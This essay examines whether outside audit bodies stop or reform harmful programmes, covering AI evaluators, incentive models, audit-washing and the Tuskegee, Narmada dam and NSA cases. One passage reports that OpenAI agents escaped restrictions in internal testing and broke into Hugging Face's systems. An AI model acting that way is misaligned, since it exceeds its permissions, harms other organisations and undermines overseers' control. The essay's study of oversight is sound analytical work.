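# Do outside audit bodies stop or reform harmful AI deployments?

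## What an outside audit body is and what counts as change

An outside audit body examines a programme or computer system that another organisation runs and reports a judgement on it. Audit offices, commissions of inquiry, accounting firms and university researchers all do this work. In the past few years, non-profit laboratories and government institutes have begun to audit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For all of these bodies, the practical question is whether anything happens when they report that a powerful organisation's programme does harm.

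In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said that month that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The remark also appears in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

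### First, second and third parties

The operator is the organisation whose programme or AI system is under review. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a convention for classifying audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the operator audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a contract at stake, as when a city tests facial recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is ostensibly independent and usually works to standards fixed in advance. The paper's examples of third-party auditors are the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines medical AI tools before they reach the market.

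Those examples are hard to group together, because Facebook chose its examiner, whereas a maker of medical software cannot choose its regulator, the FDA. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses a narrower definition that counts any evaluation under contract to the company as second-party and reserves "third-party" for independent work. That definition is tidier, but it would exclude much of what AI companies now call third-party testing.

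The broader sense is more useful for comparing AI with other fields. In that sense, a third-party audit body examines an operator's systems or conduct and reports a judgement. It is outside the operator and is neither the operator's customer nor its supplier of other services. The operator may pay for the audit, but a firm that also sells the operator consulting does not qualify. But Raji and colleagues think that a third-party audit may be functionally indistinguishable from a first-party one when the operator picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has few obligations once the report arrives.

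### Who appoints, who pays, who reads the report

Six kinds of outsider recur in the evidence. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, and real bodies often depart from it.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Whom it reports to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review commission | A minister, a legislature or the operator's own head, for one programme or event | Whoever appointed it | Whoever appointed it, often with a public version |
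| Standing body (inspector general, ombudsman, audit office) | A government or legislature, under a statute | The public budget | The legislature, the agency's head, the public |
| Commercial auditor | Usually the operator | Usually the operator | The operator's board, sometimes shareholders or a regulator |
| Invited AI evaluator | The AI company, by agreement | The company, donors or a government | The company, and the public as far as the agreement allows |
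| Uninvited researcher | Nobody | A university, foundation or newspaper | The public |
| Regulator | A government or legislature, under a statute | The public budget or fees on industry | The government, the legislature and the courts |

A standing audit body can check later what happened to its advice, but a review commission dissolves once it has reported, so somebody else has to check. Regulators can usually order changes and punish refusals, while most other audit bodies can only recommend changes.

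The invited evaluator is the newest of the six. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess models and safeguards inside the company. The assessors may receive source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with staff, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though its findings will also be published. An outsider who works inside a company with access to its internal systems is an embedded evaluator. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

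*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that a company controls the terms of the work whether it opts in or commissions and pays for it. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, for use "where appropriate". On that account, the company still makes the decision, informed by the outside assessment.

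One organisation can occupy several rows of the table. The list of evaluations that accompanies METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels the report on OpenAI's GPT-5 "Partnership" and the report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". A government body may also act as an invited evaluator. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives its mission as equipping governments with evidence about the safety of those models, so its intended reader is a government even when a company has supplied the model.

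### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference affects what one can expect to follow from a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is more demanding because it requires a qualified party to systematically examine an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to determine whether stated information is accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard.

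Suppose a company claims its model refuses requests for help in breaking into computer networks. An evaluator sends the model a thousand such requests and counts the refusals. An auditor checks whether the count satisfies the limit in the company's written safety policy, and whether the model on sale is the one the evaluator tested. Without a written limit, the auditor has nothing to compare the count with. This is why the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), asked for criteria for audits and auditors, and for each audit's scope and method to be disclosed.

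*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. It argues that an audit requires both an analysis of performance and an organisation that faces consequences or is otherwise responsible for acting on the result. Many published "audits" of AI systems are only evaluations under this definition.

"Assurance" has two meanings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an activity broader than an audit. The assessor examines how people designed and built the system as well as what it does, works throughout the system's life, and tries to help improve it. The paper describes an audit as mostly coming after deployment and looking for failures. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" for the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve, which they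 grade on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. They also borrow the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the auditor's narrower job. For example, a reader may take "audited" to mean "safe".

### A ladder of outcomes

A review can have five results, ranked here roughly from least to most change. The first is no change. The second is disclosure only, where the operator publishes or admits the finding but carries on as before. The third is reform, where the activity continues under changed rules, design, management or oversight. The fourth is suspension, where the activity stops for a time, and the fifth is termination, where it stops for good. "Halt" covers both suspension and termination.

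Where a real case falls on the ladder depends on how one defines the activity. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter, after criticism of bias in its automatic picture cropping, published the code and offered rewards to outsiders who found further faults. Twitter also stopped using the algorithm for most image previews. That is close to termination for the cropping algorithm, but only a small reform of how Twitter shows pictures.

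Some results do not fit on the ladder. Audits of the algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used in its student-grant work led to recourse for the people affected. Recourse repairs past harm but does not establish how the agency behaves afterwards. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) includes the UK Information Commissioner's fine on TikTok, for improper use of children's data, among the significant results of audits, but the fine likewise does not establish what TikTok then did with the data.

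Researchers can mistake two outcomes for success. In the first, a halted activity continues under another sponsor. If a city's police force cancels its contract for a crime-prediction system and the state police sign one with the same vendor, a study of the city would record a termination even though residents notice no difference. In the second, a reform does not last. Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but it took repeated audits to reveal that the discrimination was continuing, according to Raji and colleagues. A researcher who stopped checking after Facebook's announcement would have recorded a reform.

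An audit can also be worse than no audit. Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a harmful practice look approved. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The claim did not address the legal challenges to how the company had obtained its pictures of faces.

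### Why the effect is hard to measure

Acceptance is the easiest thing to count because operators often reply to recommendations in writing, but an operator that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it. If an operator accepts eight of a review's ten recommendations and carries out five, and two of those five reduce harm, one can truthfully report a success rate of 80, 50 or 20 per cent. The drop from 50 to 20 is the least likely to show up in official replies. For example, an agency may follow a recommendation to have an official approve each automated decision, but this won't reduce harm if the official approves them all.

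With AI systems, even the harm is hard to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the test settings. A model that scores better after a fix may therefore behave no better in use. Companies also keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks.

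The best count so far of company responses to frontier AI evaluations depends heavily on how a response is defined. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a definite mitigation, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly credited it to the finding.

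This count does not distinguish companies that quietly repair a flaw from companies that ignore it. Quiet repairs probably occur. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The 86 per cent is better read as an upper limit on the share of serious findings that companies ignored, and as a fairly direct measure of how often outsiders cannot tell whether a company acted.

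It is also hard to attribute change to an audit. An audit's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Newspapers, courts and voters often press the same operator at the same time. In the Facebook case, researchers had published evidence of discrimination, and the ACLU, acting for fair-housing groups, a union and individual job seekers, had to demand access to the advertising system as part of a legal settlement. The published evidence helped the litigants, whose case then opened the system to further evidence-gathering. If the change required both the audits and the litigation, there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

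OpenAI's decision to admit four outside evaluators raises the same difficulty. In the summer of 2026 its agents had escaped restrictions during internal testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had then signed the White House document, and ITPro reported the new agreements in the same week as a California state lawsuit against the company. Any of these events might have been enough to prompt the decision.

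Comparing reviewed programmes with unreviewed ones does not prove that a review caused a change either, because governments choose what to review and may choose programmes that were already about to change. Internal papers that record why an operator acted help a good deal. A dated sequence of events also helps, although it cannot rule out an unrecorded cause. Assigning auditors at random solves the selection problem, but nobody assigns national inquiries that way.

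### Seven questions for every case

Cases as different as a royal commission and a week of model testing become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. What triggered the review? It may follow a statutory timetable, a complaint or a scandal. Complaints are an uneven guide: Raji and colleagues cite research in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems to city hotlines.

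2. Who appointed it? The answer should include who paid and who set the terms. Pymetrics, a seller of hiring software, helped its auditors to frame the questions they would ask about it.

3. What could it see? Access means the systems, records and people that the body can examine. The auditor of HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models.

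4. What could it compel? Authority may extend to evidence, a reply, a change or a stop, and a body with power over one of these may have none over the rest. Casper and colleagues also looked for uptake by policymakers. They documented it for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

5. Did it publish? HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Secrecy can occasionally serve reform, however. The US board that inspects accounting firms withholds its criticism of defects that a firm repairs within twelve months, which gives the firm a reason to repair them.

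6. Who followed up? Follow-up means checking, after the report, whether the operator made the promised change and whether the change lasts. An operator's own progress report is weak evidence of either.

7. What changed? The answer is a rung on the ladder, together with the date on which somebody last checked and a note of whether anyone else had taken the activity over.

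## Why a powerful organisation would act on an outside finding

Most outside audit bodies cannot order an operator to do anything, so an operator that changes course after a critical report must have its own reason. The most obvious reason is fear that someone more powerful will act on the report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as a rule that an organisation complies if and only if k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of complying, ρ the chance of detection, F the penalty, and L the other losses that detection brings.

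### The operator's calculation

The rule is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real operator.

Suppose a programme is worth 100 to its operator and would cost 30 to reform. If a court, regulator or legislature forced it to stop, the operator would lose 200, made up of the programme's 100 and another 100 in fines, wasted investment and lost trust. Assume also that a reformed programme runs no risk of a forced stop, and that the operator cares only about its average payoff. If the chance of a forced stop is p, the operator's average payoff is 100 − 200p from carrying on unchanged, 100 − 30 = 70 from reforming the programme, and 0 from giving it up.

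| Chance of a forced stop | Carry on | Reform | Give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| 15% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | 70 | 0 |

Reform is better than carrying on when 200p exceeds 30, that is, when p exceeds 15 per cent. Carrying on is worse than giving up only when p exceeds 50 per cent. Even then, an operator that can reform would do so, because 70 is better than 0. The 50 per cent threshold therefore matters only if reform is unavailable, or if the reformed programme would still face a risk above 35 per cent (70 − 200 × 0.35 = 0).

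Suppose an outside report raises p from 5 to 10 per cent. The expected loss from carrying on rises from 10 to 20, which is still less than the cost of reform, so the operator does nothing. A report that raises p from 5 to 20 per cent brings the expected loss to 40, and the operator reforms. The two reports could be equally accurate and describe the same harm, and may differ only in whether a court or legislature was ready to use them. Someone counting responses would then find many reports with no visible effect, as Casper and colleagues did for frontier AI, even if every report put some pressure on the operator.

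On this model, reviews should lead to reform more often than to a halt, because a much smaller threat is enough to prompt reform and reform pays better whenever it is available. Halts should come from operators that carried on unchanged and were forced to stop (one in ten of them at p = 10 per cent), and from programmes that aren't worth repairing. If the programme were worth only 25, a forced stop would cost 125 and reform at 30 would never pay. The operator would carry on until p passed 20 per cent and then quit. Twitter's picture-cropping algorithm may have been such a programme, since Twitter could show most pictures well without it.

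The chance of a forced stop, p, depends on whether somebody finds the fault and whether somebody acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example of the first step. An auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent in one audit, and about 69 per cent over three. Suppose a regulator then stops half of the operators whose faults the auditor finds. In a single year p is 16 per cent, and reform is just worthwhile for the operator. If the audits are the same but the regulator stops only a quarter of those operators, p is 8 per cent and the operator carries on.

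### Motives other than fear, and reforms that are only for show

An operator may not have known about the harm, in which case a report can prompt it to act without any threat. A report may also persuade managers who knew of the harm but thought it was small. Engineers or doctors on the staff may treat a finding as binding because their profession does. Other staff may have been objecting for years, and an outside report gives them a document that their managers cannot suppress. Raji and colleagues mention reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

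The model omits these factors, all of which lower the threshold. If managers would themselves pay 25 to avoid the harm, the net cost of reform is 5, and reform is worthwhile once p exceeds 2.5 per cent.

The model also includes only one kind of reform, at one price. Suppose the operator could instead spend 5 on a new policy document and an ethics committee, and that this would bring p back down from 20 per cent to 5. This cosmetic change yields 100 − 5 − 10 = 85, against 70 for real reform. Real reform is the better choice for the operator only if outsiders see through the cosmetic change often enough to keep p above 12.5 per cent, so it matters whether anyone checks after the report.

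Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, develop this idea formally for companies that sell AI systems. The vendor chooses how auditable to make its system and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then chooses how closely to monitor it. A customer that cannot easily switch vendors gains little from evidence of a fault, so it monitors less. Penalties also depend on evidence. The vendor's best strategy, which they call "proxy compliance", is to provide exactly the auditability that buyers require and spend less on reducing harm than would be best for society.

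In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it to 37 per cent. With lower switching costs, it falls to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. The zero depends on parameters they chose for illustration. It also depends on the vendor being unable to weaken the audit by limiting what it discloses, a protection that evaluators invited by a company often lack.

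### What a clean report is worth

The discussion so far has assumed an honest auditor. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng list this as one of the two most cited definitions in *Measuring Audit Quality*. An auditor can fail at either step, and outsiders see the same clean report in both cases.

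Suppose, again for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 AI systems (20 per cent) are harmful. The auditor detects half of the harmful systems and raises a false alarm over 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 100 harmful and 40 harmless systems, and gives clean reports to the other 100 harmful and 760 harmless ones. A clean report gives some reassurance, because it lowers the chance that a system is harmful from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent (100 / 860).

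Now suppose the auditor is just as skilled and raises the same false alarms, but reports only one in ten of the real problems it detects. Of the 950 systems it approves, 190 are harmful, and of the 50 it flags, 10 are harmful. Both rates are 20 per cent, the same as among all 1,000 systems, so neither a clean report nor an adverse one carries any information about whether a system is harmful.

| Auditor | Harmful systems approved | Harmless systems approved | Chance that an approved system is harmful |
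| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects half, reports everything | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| Detects half, reports one in ten real problems and every false alarm | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| Detects half, reports one in ten of both | 190 | 796 | 19% |
| Detects one in ten, reports everything | 180 | 760 | 19% |

The exact figure of 20 per cent assumes that the auditor suppresses real findings but keeps false alarms. This could happen if it negotiated away the serious findings and filled its report with trivial ones. If a timid auditor suppresses both at the same rate, its clean reports are still almost worthless, but its criticism can deserve attention because 10 of its 14 adverse findings are real. That is 71 per cent, the same share as for the auditor that reports everything.

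Let h be the share of systems that are harmful, d the share of harmful systems that the auditor detects, r the share of detected problems that it reports, and f the share of harmless systems that it wrongly reports as harmful. After a clean report, the chance that a system is harmful is h(1 − rd) / [h(1 − rd) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]. This is lower than h only if rd is greater than f, meaning that the auditor reports a harmful system more often than a harmless one.

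The last row of the table covers an honest auditor facing an operator that hides things. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. If concealment cuts the detection rate to 10 per cent, a clean report is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the auditor is honest.

When auditors stay silent, their usual motive is money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many AI assessors are small and depend on income from the companies they assess. Some assessors may also hold shares in those companies or hope to work for them later. Raji and colleagues cite research that found car owners tended to stop using emissions-testing stations that failed their cars. They also cite a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund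 paid them.

If the auditor reports only one problem in ten but the public believes it reports them all, people will estimate the chance of harm at 12 per cent when it is 20, and will put less pressure on the operator. If that lowers the chance of a forced stop from 20 per cent to 10, the audit will have led an operator that was about to reform to carry on as before.

### The sceptical case

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument that audits often reassure people without providing control. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1999) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability, and argued that those demands are a poor match for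 what audits can do. An auditor can rarely judge surgery or teaching directly, so it checks the organisation's own procedures and records, and the organisation learns to produce good records.

Power wrote in The Independent that demanding audits are often necessary, and that without strict external oversight there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. But he objected to a narrow kind of audit that displaces more public, local and face-to-face forms of accountability. Maltby disputes his thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, though she grants that it has had extraordinary success. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addresses criticism about the mechanism behind the effects he described, and offers a model in which the audit trail itself shapes the organisation.

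Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu raise a similar suspicion about audits of algorithms in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce, because the operator gets credit without doing the work. Their best evidence comes from privacy cases, which the US Federal Trade Commission often settles by requiring the company to obtain outside assessments. These assessments test the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

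A company can audit-wash without making a false statement. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) describes a press release in which HireVue said its auditor had found that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Few readers of the press release would have guessed how little the auditor had examined.

A formal audit standard does not necessarily lead to limits on how software is used. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compared five audits of DNA-analysis software with the American standard for such audits and concluded that all five could pass as compliant. The standard's developers wanted audits to restrict the use of the software wherever it had failed in testing, but the five audits avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. The standard allowed this because it often required laboratories only to "address"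 or "consider" a matter. Laboratories already cite compliance with the standard to convince judges that the software's results are reliable.

This evidence shows that audit-washing happens but not how common it is, since Goodman and Tréhu chose their cases to illustrate a danger. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026) argues that fairness audits in general serve to legitimise the systems they examine, but supporting that claim would require a count of audits.

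### How a sponsor can lose control of its own review

The auditor model also provides a reply to the sceptics, because a clean report can reassure people who understand the auditor's habits only if that auditor would have reported a problem. In the example, approval lowers the chance of harm to 12 per cent when it comes from an auditor that condemns half of the harmful systems it examines. An operator or minister who wants a review to deflect blame therefore needs reviewers known for their independence, who have their own reputations to protect. The political scientist Jordan Tama's theory that commissions can drive change during crises is consistent with this argument.

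Facebook, for example, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and chose Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, to lead it with the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their final report, published in July 2020, Murphy and Cacace called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights" and criticized its general approach as too reactive and piecemeal.

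Facebook's response to the audit supports the sceptics. The company did not have to adopt the recommendations. It made some changes during the audit, including hiring a senior official for civil rights, but its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make every change the auditors called for. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, said that without action by Facebook, the recommendations were "a road map without a vehicle". Goodman and Tréhu conclude that damage to reputation was not enough to force reform. Murphy later wrote, however, that the audit had produced important tangible outcomes, and that Facebook's later crises had overshadowed them.

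Facebook could still decide how to respond to the auditors, even though it no longer controlled what they said. Findings have more effect when someone with authority uses them. In two American criminal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, federal courts excluded results from DNA software because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own validation studies.

The disagreement is therefore partly about who reads the audit. A judge who reads a validation study closely can tell whether it is strong, but a customer reading a press release usually can't. Audit-washing should work best where readers can't see the report or learn how often the auditor finds fault.

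### Evidence that would decide between them

If the sceptics are right, audited operators should do about as much harm as similar unaudited ones, even when they accept every recommendation. Systems with clean reports should be harmful nearly as often as unexamined systems. Auditors should also report fewer problems when the operator chooses them than when someone else assigns them to the same operator.

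The sceptics' case would be weaker if panels appointed to calm a scandal often reported against the people who appointed them, and if expensive changes followed and lasted for years. Internal papers could show whether the report prompted those changes or only described what the operator had already decided to do. They could also test the fear model. If operators often made expensive reforms when no court, regulator or legislature was likely to act, persuasion, professional norms or a willingness to correct honest mistakes would explain most of those reforms, and giving auditors stronger legal backing would matter less than the model implies.

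## Case histories of reviews followed by a halt

Sometimes a panel criticises the institution that set it up, and the programme it reviewed then stops. This happened with a US government study of syphilis, a World Bank loan for a dam in India, and the US government's bulk collection of telephone records. In each case, reporters, protesters, judges or legislators were also putting pressure on the institution, so the order of events is the best available guide to what the panel added.

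### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, about two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to follow the course of the untreated disease. Mohamed writes in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study (1932–1972)* that the study's leaders did not tell the men the truth about its purposes, risks or benefits. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice and becoming widely available, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, but the doctors did not offer it to the men. The CDC, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, belonged to the Public Health Service and was running the study by the 1960s.

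Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1966 and again in 1968. In February 1969 the CDC convened a panel to review it. Most of the members were doctors, none was Black, and they treated the study mainly as a medical problem. Most feared that penicillin might harm elderly men with late-stage disease, and thought nobody would ever be able to collect such data again. One member, Gene Stollerman, argued for treating the men, but the others disagreed, and the study continued with the support of the local medical societies.

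The 1969 review was probably worse than no review. Until then, the CDC had only its own opinion to set against Buxtun's, but the review gave it the backing of outside experts. The CDC then left the men untreated for three more years.

Buxtun eventually took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972. On 24 August Merlin DuVal, an assistant secretary in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, announced a new Ad Hoc Advisory Panel. The department oversaw the Public Health Service, so this panel, like the earlier one, was appointed from inside the government, though by a more senior official. According to SNAC's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel*, an entry in an archival catalogue, DuVal authorized it to examine whether the study was justified, whether it should continue, and whether the department's rules properly protected patients. Broadus Butler,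 the president of Dillard University, chaired it. Five of the nine members were Black, and the panel included lawyers, a theologian and a trade-union leader as well as doctors.

In October 1972 the panel advised DuVal to stop the study, and a month later he announced its end. The panel concluded that the study was "ethically unjustified" because its results were meagre compared with the known risks to the men. DuVal acted on interim advice, as the panel did not deliver its final report until 28 April 1973.

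When the study ended, the men still needed treatment for a curable disease that doctors had only been observing. In March 1973, about five months after advising that the study stop, the panel finally advised the department's secretary to have the Public Health Service provide the survivors with all necessary medical care. Fred Gray, a civil rights lawyer, sued the government that year for $1.8 billion. The government settled in 1974 for $10 million and promised the surviving men medical care for life. By then penicillin had been the standard treatment for about thirty years.

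The two panels are an unusually good comparison because they examined the same study three years apart and came to opposite conclusions. But the appointer, the membership, the mandate and what the public knew all changed between 1969 and 1972, and two panels are too few to show which change mattered most. The press story is the strongest candidate, because without it there would have been no second panel. DuVal could have ended the study in July with a memorandum, and he would have struggled to defend continuing it whatever the panel advised. Waiting for the panel may even have delayed the halt by a few months.

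The panel had a better chance of influencing what came next, although the credit is hard to divide there too. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the study in February and March 1973, before the final report was ready. The Medical Independent (2023), an Irish newspaper for doctors, traces the National Research Act to those hearings. Congress passed the Act in 1974. It required institutions that received federal health research money to have a board review any research on human subjects, and it set up a temporary national commission to work out ethical principles for such research. Congress did not create the permanent body that the Butler panel had asked for, which would have had the power to regulate all federally funded research on people.

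Review boards existed before 1974. Since 1966, the Public Health Service had required the researchers it funded to submit their plans to a committee, while its own study at Tuskegee continued.

### The World Bank and the Sardar Sarovar dam

In 1985 the World Bank lent $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam and canal on the Narmada River in western India. The dam was to be 455 feet high, and the project was to provide irrigation and drinking water for two states and electricity for three. Proponents said it would benefit up to 40 million people. The reservoir would flood land in 245 villages, where many of the residents were tribal families who farmed, fished and gathered. A protest movement grew in the valley, and foreign campaigners supported it. In 1991 Barber Conable, then the Bank's president, asked for an independent review, the first of any project the Bank had funded.

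Bradford Morse, a former US congressman and former head of the United Nations Development Programme, led the review with Thomas Berger, a Canadian authority on human rights and the environment. The terms were good compared with those of most commissioned reviews. The Bank paid about $945,000, but the reviewers hired their own consultants. They gathered data from the Bank, the Indian government and campaign groups, held meetings in dozens of villages, and went to places that Bank and government officials had never visited. This account comes from the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), a staff memorandum with the day's press releases attached.

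The reviewers delivered their report on 18 June 1992 to Lewis Preston, who had succeeded Conable. They found that neither the Bank nor India had properly assessed how the project would affect people. At least 240,000 stood to lose land or homes, 100,000 of them to the reservoir and 140,000 to the canal, and those affected by the canal had no resettlement plan when the Bank approved the loan. The Bank had also let construction proceed while the environmental studies were still under way, so the reviewers believed the studies could not influence the design. Morse praised the Bank's rules as the most advanced of any international lender but complained that the Bank did not follow them.

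The report was damning, and its main recommendation was that the Bank should "take a step back". At the press conference, Morse explained that construction should halt until the studies were complete. When reporters asked whether the Bank should also stop paying out the loan, he said the review was not recommending that.

In September they sent the Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, a paper called *Next Steps* on how to carry on. Morse and Berger objected in a letter to Preston on 13 October, with copies to the directors. Writing for the Independent Review (1992), they complained that the paper ignored or misrepresented their main findings, and they gave examples:

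- The managers wrote that only about 24,000 would lose more than a set share of their land to the canal. The figure referred to families, so the number of people was at least 120,000.
- The managers accepted a plan by the state of Madhya Pradesh to give landless families one hectare each. An Indian tribunal had decided in 1979 that two hectares was the minimum.
- The managers took comfort from the absence so far of severe ecological damage. The dam had not yet held back any water.
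- The managers assured the directors that staff had discussed the river-flow data at length with the review's specialists. The discussions were three telephone calls, and by the second the Bank's man still had no daily flow figures.

This document shows how an operator can set aside a report without rejecting it. The managers did not dispute most of the findings, but they described the report in milder terms than its own to the people who would decide, most of whom would never read 400 technical pages. Morse and Berger could correct that description only as private citizens, because their commission had dissolved in June and, as they wrote, "All of us have returned to our private lives." They offered to meet Preston and the directors.

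Ten days later the directors voted to continue the loan. Several rich countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, voted against. The majority attached conditions on resettlement and the environment that India had to meet by the end of March 1993. As that deadline arrived, India told the Bank it would do without the rest of the loan, about $170 million.

India formally ended the loan itself, but it was about to miss the conditions, and withdrawing spared both sides a public cancellation. The review contributed indirectly. The directors would hardly have set such conditions without Morse and Berger's findings, and the conditions pushed India to withdraw. The protesters deserve at least as much credit. They had been fighting the project for years, Japan had already withdrawn its money for the dam's turbines in 1990, and without the campaign Conable would have had no reason to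 ask for a review.

The episode also changed the Bank. On the day Morse reported, two American campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the International Rivers Network, called for a permanent appeals body that would have access to the Bank's documents and take complaints directly from people harmed by its projects. Lori Udall of the Environmental Defense Fund estimated the cost at about $5 million a year. In September 1993 the Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel, a standing body of three members that investigates complaints from people affected by Bank projects about whether the Bank followed its own policies. It has since received well over a hundred complaints. The review was again one cause among several. Barney Frank, who chaired the relevant subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, had made clear that money for the Bank's fund for poor countries depended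 on such a reform.

India finished the dam without the Bank. The Supreme Court of India held up construction for several years in the 1990s after the protest movement sued, then allowed it to resume in 2000. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the dam in 2017 at the full planned height of 455 feet. The Bank's lending ended after the review, but for most of the families in the valley the review at best delayed displacement. It may also have left them worse off, because after March 1993 the Bank had no further payments it could withhold to enforce resettlement conditions.

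### The Oversight Board and bulk phone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect records of a large share of the telephone calls made in the United States. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only in June 2013, when The Guardian published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

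Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a standing body to check that counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. The president nominates its five members, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them. The board can examine classified records but can't order an agency to do anything. It had got its first full-time chair only weeks before the leak. A group of senators asked it to investigate.

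The Board published its report on 23 January 2014. It concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. It also found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The two dissenting members thought the programme was lawful but joined the majority on most of the other recommendations.

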